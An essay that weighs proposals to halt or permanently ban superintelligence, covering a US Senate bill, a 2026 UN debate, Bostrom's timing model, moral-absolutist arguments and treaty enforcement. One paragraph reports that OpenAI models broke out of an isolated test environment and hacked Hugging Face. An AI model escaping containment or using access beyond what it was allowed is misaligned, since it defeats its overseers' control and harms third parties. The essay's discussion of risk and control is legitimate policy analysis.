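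Giella reports that in his Senate speech after the November elections, Sanders said that if a toy injured children, the authorities would investigate the manufacturer, and if a restaurant made its customers ill, the state would shut it down. These comparisons are good arguments for an AI regulator but weaker ones for a permanent ban, because a restaurant can usually reopen once it has fixed the problem.

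### Who supports the bill, and its prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

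Both men know the industry from working in it, and they support a law that could shut down their employers' most ambitious projects. That makes their endorsements more persuasive than a politician's, although the views of a few employees don't show what most of their colleagues think. Cerón Uribe objects to taking a gamble, but better odds might justify it, so he gives no more reason than Scholz does for making the ban permanent.

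Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed it the day it was announced, before the full text was available. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, agrees that the country needs an AI agency, and told the Senate so in 2023. He could also accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He objects to a permanent, unilateral US ban.

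The narrower definition published later that month does not address his objection, because the ban would still be permanent and start with one country. The sponsors could resolve the objection to permanence by adding a condition for lifting the ban. They would lose little, since none of their stated reasons requires the ban to continue after the danger has passed.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but would not endorse their ban. He told Roll Call that the problem needed "a more measured approach". He had already called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to make an enforceable AI deal that each side could verify. Sanders also wants the two leaders to agree on limits, so he and Steinhauser disagree mainly about whether the United States should begin with a ban of its own.

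The bill had no number when the sponsors published it, and Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By early December it had not become law, and Sanders was still urging his colleagues to pass it. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he will have to reintroduce it in January. The new Democratic majority should be more receptive, but a ban would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

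## The case against halting development

The Sanders–Casar bill would need Donald Trump's signature, and he thinks the danger is a hoax. The more careful arguments against a halt mostly come from people who take the danger seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) accepts that AI could kill everyone but still suggests moving quickly towards AGI.

Opponents argue that rivals would keep developing AI, that delay would lead to avoidable deaths, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, that progress would jump when the halt ended, and that enforcement would give governments too much power. The first argument applies mainly to a halt in one country. The other four apply more strongly to a worldwide halt, so a treaty that also stopped rivals would make those problems worse.

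### The United Nations debate of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called fears about AI overblown. Trump wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

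Ten days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He said the people who had warned about global warming were now warning that AI would kill everyone. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he did promise some oversight at home, with the Department of Justice watching AI closely.

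Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day, at a meeting that France had called. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them. Altman wanted accidents reported quickly and the details shared through secure channels, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). These requests fall well short of a halt. Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, but both companies had released new models in the week or so since the men first called for a slower pace.

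Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the executives and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Earlier that week 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, had declared that AI must stay under human control, but the United States and China abstained. Even the worried governments mostly asked for binding safety rules rather than a halt.

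### Rivals would continue

Amodei has argued that if every AI company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The technology is worth a great deal to their economies and armies, and he doesn't see how anyone could persuade them to give it up. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, though Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese developers would probably be ahead by the end of it, and they and their government would then make the decisions about safety.

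Bostrom adds that governments might exempt national security work. The research would then move from companies to the military, which would put more effort into weapons and disclose less about its work.

This is a strong argument against a halt in one country, and most of the campaigners accept it. Yudkowsky, MIRI's researchers and PauseAI all want an international agreement for this reason. The argument applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would bind American companies while diplomats were still looking for partners. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gave a partial answer after the UN meetings. His *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) urged every country to shut its market to AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. That would put some pressure on foreign companies without a treaty, but it wouldn't stop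 a government from building AI for its own army.

Campaigners also dispute that winning the race is worth anything. Miotti argues that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first loses along with everyone else, and China's leaders have as much reason to stop as America's. This argument can persuade only leaders who accept that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and Trump has said that he doesn't.

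The evidence on whether China would cooperate is mixed. Fu Cong warned against countries "banding together" in technology blocs, and open-source models are very hard to withdraw once people have copied them. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within days of the Security Council meeting, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident channel falls far short of a limit on training, but these agreements make it harder to argue that China would refuse even to talk.

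Bostrom himself thinks a limited deal could work. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when they came close to building dangerous systems, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. If an agreement included all the leading countries, the argument that a rival would pull ahead would apply only if a country cheated, so its strength would depend on how many secret data centres inspectors and spies could find.

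### The lives that delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence with Russian roulette, because refusing to play that game keeps people safe, whereas everyone is already in danger without superintelligence.

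He begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Suppose there is a probability *x* that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Even a 90% risk of extinction, the low end of MIRI's estimate, would meet this condition. But the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

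Stop AI would choose never, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to wait, so the more relevant question is how long a wait is worthwhile. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of extinction starts at *p*₀ and research reduces it at a steady rate *r*. Each person's yearly chance of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

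*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The reasoning behind the formula is that another year of research is worth having as long as it removes more risk than the year costs in ordinary deaths. The formula gives these results for four combinations of risk and progress:

| Starting risk of extinction | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best wait | Remaining risk at launch |
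|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 95% | 2% | 28 years | 54% |

Most of the waits are under ten years, which matches the general pattern Bostrom reports. But nine years is a long pause by the standards of this debate, so anyone who starts from a 50% risk could use his model to argue for one. The model is much better evidence against a permanent ban, or against waiting for a guarantee of safety. The wait in the last row is almost the thirty years Yudkowsky suggested, but it ends with a launch that is more likely than not to kill everyone, which Yudkowsky would never accept.

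The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's people die each year. Bostrom's figure is 2.5%, because he spreads the risk of death evenly over a person's remaining years, although most of it comes in old age. A more realistic death rate would favour a longer wait.

A more basic objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, while a few decades of delay would make little difference to most of them. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He warns at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that anyone judging which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors. His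 defenders can add that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still calls Bostrom's and Amodei's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

People might also get many of the medical benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre says developers could build controllable AI tools to cure diseases. If he is right, delaying superintelligence would do much less harm. Bostrom agrees, saying that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to see it. The potential for such medical progress is a good reason to exempt medical AI from a halt, as Yudkowsky said he might.

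Longer life is a stronger reason than prosperity to develop AI quickly. The economist Chad Jones found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, though longer lives could justify more risk, according to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*. Both benefits count mainly against a worldwide halt, because if one country stopped alone, developers elsewhere could still find life-extending cures.

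### Whether faster progress is safer

Bostrom's model concerns how long individuals live. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to survive.

In the simplest version of their model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which the risk is 1% a year. The chance of surviving this stage is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if it lasts 20 years, and 0.99⁵, or 95%, if it lasts five. If technology stops advancing during this stage, the risk never ends and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. The same arithmetic supports Stop AI's demand for permanent safety, but in this model it counts against a permanent ban.

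They also expect people to spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk would therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

Whether halting development reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which add up for as long as people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Building superintelligence sooner would not make that event safer and would leave less time to prepare.

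Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) took this into account when they presented *Existential Risk and Growth* to economists that January. They listed three conditions under which someone who cares only about survival should want faster AI development:

- AI will soon speed up technological progress of every kind.
- The danger comes mainly from the level of technology, or at least does not grow much faster than the speed of progress.
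- Policymakers will strike the best balance between safety and consumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the second condition, because they think the danger comes from building one particular thing. The third looked doubtful in autumn 2026, when the president of the leading AI country was calling the threat a hoax. The philosopher David Thorstad had already raised similar objections to the 2020 version of the model, arguing that real governments may not behave optimally and that more safety work may not be enough to contain the risk.

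Faster, please!, which supports rapid progress, concludes from the economists' work that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. That might include a ban on superintelligence alone, if it left other technology free to advance. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is strong evidence against stopping technology permanently, but much weaker evidence against pausing one part of it.

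### Studying the systems themselves

Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a company has an AGI ready to use, researchers can test the real system in confinement and have it help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress on safety, lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and slower gains after that. On this view, a month's delay does far more for safety after AGI arrives than before. He suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers hurry to build AGI and then pause before deploying it widely, usually for months or a few years.

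He adds that pausing too early might seem pointless, making people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. During the later pause, developers could use test results to decide how long to wait. In his model, though, the tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Much of the advice follows from the model's assumption of a burst of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption because they think the first system able to defeat humanity might leave nobody to learn from it. Stopping would also be difficult in practice, because developers would have to do it when going ahead was most tempting. Bostrom accepts that nobody knows which company leads and that any lead is worth only a few months, so a leader could not wait long alone. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI was not trapped in a race and had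 slowed down alone before. A late pause of a year or more would still need the other leading companies to stop, and probably the kind of agreement and inspections that campaigners want to set up now.

The argument that researchers need new frontier models to study is weak against a short halt, because they can still learn much from existing systems, but it is stronger against a long halt. It hardly applies to the Statement on Superintelligence, which would still let companies build an AGI for researchers to study.

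### What would build up during a halt

Engineers could keep improving chips and methods while large training runs were banned. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, the same chips would achieve 243 times as much (3⁵) after a five-year pause. Many of these gains could arrive in the first training run after the pause, rather than reaching people gradually through successive models.

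Bostrom fears that a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a halt would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In his most extreme case, the ban lasts until someone can build a superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control it. Finke points out that developers who knew when a halt would end could also prepare for it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so companies could add many chips soon after the limits expired.

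The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. The 2023 letter would have stopped only training, so this objection applied to it fully, although little could build up in six months. MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict research and chip manufacture. If that cut research to a tenth of its former level, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion, the same chips would achieve only about 1.7 times as much after five years. Governments could also raise the compute limit in stages, which is how Finke expects an agreement to end.

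A worldwide halt carries the greatest risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when development resumes, because advances made during the halt would go unused until then. If only one country stopped, developers elsewhere would keep using each advance as it came.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

Restricting research is the best protection against a jump in capabilities, but it is also the part of a halt that would require the most policing. Bostrom worries that the agencies built to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian government. He also thinks a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The officials in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each time they considered ending the pause, they would have little personal reason not to wait a little longer. Competition between rival developers would probably prevent this,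 but a single international body with wide discretion would have no competitors.

He thinks the danger is greater if the ban comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He is more comfortable with a company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. Yudkowsky would call such a pause useless for the same reason.

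Opponents can fairly use both this argument and the one about rivals, because they apply to different kinds of halt. A halt that leaves some countries out lets rivals continue, and one that includes every country needs a powerful authority to enforce it.

Campaigners answer that AI development is already concentrating power. MIRI's drafters fear that a handful of people could control a superintelligence, and Altman warned the Security Council of a future in which "power is concentrated, decisions are opaque". If AI companies are heading for that future, a treaty organisation answerable to many governments might be less dangerous. But MIRI's draft would leave control with the United States and China, so other countries could reasonably see it as the "digital hegemony" that Fu Cong complained about.

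How much state power a halt requires depends on its scope. Inspecting the largest data centres would affect a few companies, and governments already run comparable inspections at nuclear plants. Forbidding people to teach or publish certain ideas would be much more intrusive, and the argument from state power is strongest against halts that would do this.

### Doubts that superintelligence is near or uncontrollable

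These arguments matter less if the campaigners are wrong about the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much fuller case that they are wrong than Trump or Huang did. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise to benefit from it. They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that companies can limit that power with restricted permissions, monitoring and audits, even if nobody solves the alignment problem.

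Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop advanced AI from spreading. They think governments could not enforce limits on its spread for long, and that if only a few organizations controlled AI, a failure at any of them would do more damage.

Events in the software industry fit poorly with the expectation of slow change. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Those companies are unusually eager to use AI, though, so hospitals and courts may still take decades to adopt it.

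The escapes of summer 2026 are a more serious problem for their view. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The ordinary security measures that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on had failed at a company with every reason to get them right. They could fairly respond that people regained control and that engineers can build stronger barriers. The two sides disagree about whether stronger barriers would hold a much more capable system.

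If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody is about to build superintelligence, and the disaster these bans are meant to prevent will never happen. The harm a ban would do then depends on what it forbids. People would lose very little from a ban on superintelligence alone. PauseAI's proposal would stop companies from training ordinary new models, and Stop AI's would destroy the models people already use.

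## Is the refusal a moral absolute or a judgement about risk?

Someone who objects to superintelligence because of the size of the risk would build it once the danger was low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly and stay manageable should reassure that person. It would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody has the right to take the risk, however small, because that objection is a moral constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would produce better results.

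The campaigns appeal to both moral absolutes and judgements about risk, sometimes in the same document. Yudkowsky and Soares argue almost entirely from risk. Stop AI relies on risk more than its demand for a permanent ban suggests, but it also has an objection that would stand even if AI were shown to be safe.

### When each person would build

Take an invented case in which a superintelligence built today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and research halves that risk every ten years. The wait before someone would agree to build is

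wait in years = 10 × log₂(starting risk ÷ accepted risk)

| Risk the person accepts | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | None |
| 1% | 56 years | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 90 years | 56 years |
| One in a million | 189 years | 156 years |
| None | Forever | Forever |

These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out the people who would die of other causes during the wait. But they show that a large disagreement about the danger can matter less than it seems. Two people who would both accept a 1% risk would build only 33 years apart if one puts the starting risk at 50% and the other at 5%. Someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk would still build eventually, but someone who accepts no risk never would, because repeated halving never brings the risk to zero.

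The waits depend on how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk halved only every fifty years, the 56-year wait would become 282 years. If research did not reduce the risk at all, the person who accepts a 1% risk would never build superintelligence, and would sign the same petitions as someone with an absolute rule against it. An observer could tell them apart only by asking what they would do if the risk fell.

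A fixed limit of 1% can also be a moral rule expressed as a number, if the person who holds it would keep to it however many diseases a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom instead weighs the risk against the benefits, so he would accept more risk for larger benefits.

### Rules that give way

A moral theory is deontological if it holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes absolutists, who think such acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The usual objection to absolutism is a case in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Many people find it absurd that morality would forbid the torture even then.

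Threshold deontology is a response to such cases. In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander describes the version defended by the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On this view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but once enough lives are at stake, doing so becomes permissible and perhaps even a duty. The rule is easier to override when breaking it would prevent something horrible than when it would only make people better off.

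Breaking a rule against building superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, whereas in the torture case keeping the rule causes one. An absolutist and someone who weighs the risks would therefore usually both refuse to build it. They would disagree when the risk is very small, or when not building it would itself be disastrous. Suppose an asteroid were certain to destroy humanity in ten years and only a superintelligence could deflect it. An absolutist would still refuse to build one, while a threshold deontologist would probably agree to build it.

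The 170,000 deaths a day in Bostrom's argument are a harder case. Many deontologists think killing is worse than failing to save. On their view, a laboratory that released a deadly superintelligence would kill people, while one that waited would fail to save those who died of disease in the meantime. Bostrom's model gives both kinds of death equal weight. Some philosophers agree with him that the distinction makes no moral difference, and argue that letting someone die is as blameworthy as killing when the rescue would have been easy. But even they could favour waiting, because a rescue that might kill everyone isn't an easy one.

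Thresholds have their own problems. Nobody has convincingly explained why the limit should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Alexander also points out that, strangely, a rescuer one life short of the threshold could put another person in danger to reach it, and would then be allowed to kill an innocent person to save them all.

Some philosophers use a sliding scale, on which a worse act needs a stronger justification. Stepping on a baby needs a far stronger justification than stepping on a snail, and risking all of humanity would presumably need a stronger one than almost anything else. But this approach may amount to a calculation that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing, so the line between a rule and a calculation is less sharp than either side's rhetoric suggests.

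### Applying a rule to a mere chance of harm

No AI laboratory can be certain that its work would cause human extinction, so a rule against causing extinction also has to cover acts that might cause it. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to extend such a rule to risky acts and finds a serious problem with each.

If the rule forbade every act with any chance of causing extinction, it would forbid nearly everything, including the alignment research that campaigners want, because almost every act has some tiny chance of doing so. The rule would never apply to an AI company if it forbade only acts that were certain to cause extinction.

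The remaining option is a limit such as 1%, but separate acts that each stay within it can exceed it together. Suppose a government separately licenses two projects, each with an independent 0.9% risk of extinction. Each is within the limit, but the combined risk is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, and with ten projects it would be 8.6%. Huemer gives the example of criminal courts, assuming that punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If judges must be certain of guilt, they can never punish anyone, but if they accept less than certainty, the courts will eventually punish somebody innocent.

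Ignoring very small risks does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that any cut-off looks arbitrary and that small risks add up over time. A regulator could account for this accumulation by applying the limit to all projects together. With a total limit of 1%, ten equally risky projects could each carry a risk of only about 0.1%.

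### Gambling without consent

The complaint that laboratories are risking everyone's lives without permission is the most natural basis for a moral constraint, but it is hard to turn into a precise rule. One influential theory of rights says that nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents without consent. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones breaks this rule. A bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one does not, because the five would survive even if the one worker were not there.

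People killed by a superintelligence would be more like the worker on the side track. The company that built it would not need their deaths to get the benefits, so this theory gives them no special protection. The theory better fits another of Stop AI's complaints, that companies train their models on the work of writers, actors and artists without permission, though a licence fee could settle that complaint.

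The objection to gambling therefore needs a broader right not to be put in danger without one's agreement. Opponents of a permanent ban can point out that this right would forbid cars unless it applied only above some level of danger.

A moral constraint gives campaigners a powerful reply to researchers who carry on because others would continue if they resigned. A person may not break such a constraint even to stop other people from breaking it more often, so a careful laboratory may not risk everyone's lives to get ahead of a reckless one. Critics find this paradoxical, since it can lead to more wrongdoing overall. Someone whose objection rests on risk alone has to take the researchers' excuse seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject it only because they think the careful laboratory would fail too.

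### What experiments found about refused trades

Psychologists have studied people who refuse to trade certain things, whatever they are offered in return. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is an offence. The paper adds that this describes what people declare, and that their actual choices may differ.

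In one of their experiments, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on equipment and doctors' salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when he quickly chose to save the child, 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.71 when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital's other needs.

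In the other versions, the director had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Readers were less angry when the director thought for a long time (an average of 3.18) than when the director decided quickly (4.37), whereas they disliked hesitation when the choice was between a life and money.

This suggests that how an AI company frames its case matters a good deal. Offering jobs or tax revenue in return for a risk of extinction asks people to trade lives for money. People may be more willing to think about Bostrom's argument, which weighs lives against other lives, even if they reject his conclusion. Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a trade they had called outrageous once somebody redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice.

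*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested the effect of such offers in a real dispute. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. All the respondents opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they would refuse to trade, say, land for peace however much their own people gained. By this test, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees were absolutists.

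Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic deal required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. The third had no money, but Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

The money made people who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. A promise of peace and prosperity had the same effect. The symbolic concession worked much better, cutting the odds of intense anger among absolutist students roughly in half. Similar concessions by Palestinians cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. Participants did not think these concessions made the deal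 more likely to succeed, so expectations of success don't explain the change.

Some opposition to AI looks similar. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies in which most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. However, the studies asked about only four applications of AI, and a beneficial AI could still be dangerous, so someone who fears extinction could sensibly go on opposing it.

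A better test would vary the level of danger. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured opposition on principle by asking, for instance, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers note that measuring opposition based on consequences requires different questions, which vary the expected harm to civilians or how well the weapons work. A petition can't separate the two kinds of opposition, so the signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence do not show how many signatories would change their minds if the risk fell.

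### What the campaigns' own words show

Yudkowsky and Soares most clearly base their refusal on a judgement about risk, since they limit their prediction to AI built with something like current techniques and understanding. In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky also says governments should run some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs. Anyone with an absolute rule against gambling with other people's lives would find that hard to accept. The essay does mention children "who did not choose this", which is a complaint about consent, but his argument does not depend on it.

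PauseAI has reasons of both kinds. Its safety condition is a judgement about risk, though the word "guarantee", read literally, would put that condition in the bottom row of the table. When PauseAI says that nobody should ever build these systems if alignment has no solution, it reasons like the calculator whose risk never falls. Its demand for democratic control is closer to a constraint, since it would apply even to a system that everyone agreed was safe, but countries could satisfy that demand by giving permission.

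The Statement's signatories signed for different reasons, so the evidence from them is mixed. Bengio and Russell both describe what would make superintelligence acceptable, so they are weighing the risk. Harari's remark that it is "completely unnecessary" is also consistent with weighing risk, because a risk that brings no benefit isn't worth taking. Fry's claim that people could never control a superintelligence is a factual one that could turn out to be wrong, although he sounds absolute. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader, comes closest to treating the refusal as a moral absolute, because he calls building superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous.

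Stop AI's main argument also rests on a factual claim, that nobody can prove an AGI will stay safe forever, although the group looks clearly absolutist. Its organisers also weigh the risks of bad timing, saying that they will have lost little by preparing too early if AGI fails to arrive within five years, whereas preparing too late could be fatal.

Two of Stop AI's commitments are more absolute. It believes that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence, which would rule out even a perfectly safe superintelligence. It also promises never to turn violent, even though its organisers believe that everyone may die if they fail. They also defend this promise on practical grounds, arguing that violence would not work.

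### What could change their minds

New evidence can, at least in principle, change the mind of someone who refuses because they judge the risk too high. Money should have much less effect if the risk they fear is extinction. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of an airline passenger who would accept a risk of about 1%. Doubling the value of a safe flight raises that limit only to about 2%. Someone who thought the risk was 50% would need a reward a hundred times larger than the original.

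Offering critics a share of an AI company's profits would therefore do little to persuade those who object because they think the risk is too high, and it might enrage those who regard human survival as sacred. Compensation makes more sense for people who mainly fear losing their income, because it replaces what they would lose.

Symbolic concessions might work better with absolutists. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948" before any talks about the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values* also looks for ways to resolve such deadlocks, using surveys from the same conflict and historical cases. The closest equivalent in AI might be for a company to renounce the goal of building superintelligence, or to admit that it never had the right to take the risk alone. This is a guess, because a dispute over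 holy land is very different from one over computer programs. People whose refusal is a judgement about risk would ask for inspections instead of an apology.

A negotiator could learn more by asking each campaigner whether they would still refuse if the risk of extinction had fallen to one in a million and the world's democracies had voted to go ahead. Yudkowsky's reasons would give him little ground to refuse. Stop AI could accept the evidence and the vote and still refuse, because people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth.

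## Would enforcing a halt risk war?

Enforcement might lead to war, and Yudkowsky said so when he called for a halt in a 2023 essay for TIME. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement starts building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted their diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He thought allied countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would make large training runs less likely.

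### How critics read the passage, and what he says he meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked nuclear war as a lesser disaster than extinction by AI, as would anyone who thinks extinction is worse than a war that leaves survivors. Some critics thought he preferred nuclear war, as the title of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* suggests. The dispute is about how likely each disaster is. Vice wrote that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own policy would cause a nuclear war.

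Other critics quoted Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says he used neither phrase. He meant that governments would use conventional missiles to protect a ban that was already working, and that any use of nuclear weapons would be by the other side, in retaliation. He calls the taboo against using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs since the Second World War, and he also rejects violence by individuals. His complaint about "nuking" is fair, but the one about "bombing" is weaker because an airstrike is a bombing, though the misquotation does omit that governments would be enforcing a ban.

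Before writing the TIME essay, he had gone further on a podcast, imagining aloud a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. A reader in the discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quotes his later reply, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing".

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats tell North Korea that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, but he would not let the possibility stop the strike.

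### Countries that stay outside the agreement or break it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, allows any member to take "Protective Actions" under Article XII if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to. The member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force. The target can be another member or a country that never joined.

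A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continues, the Executive Council can order an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

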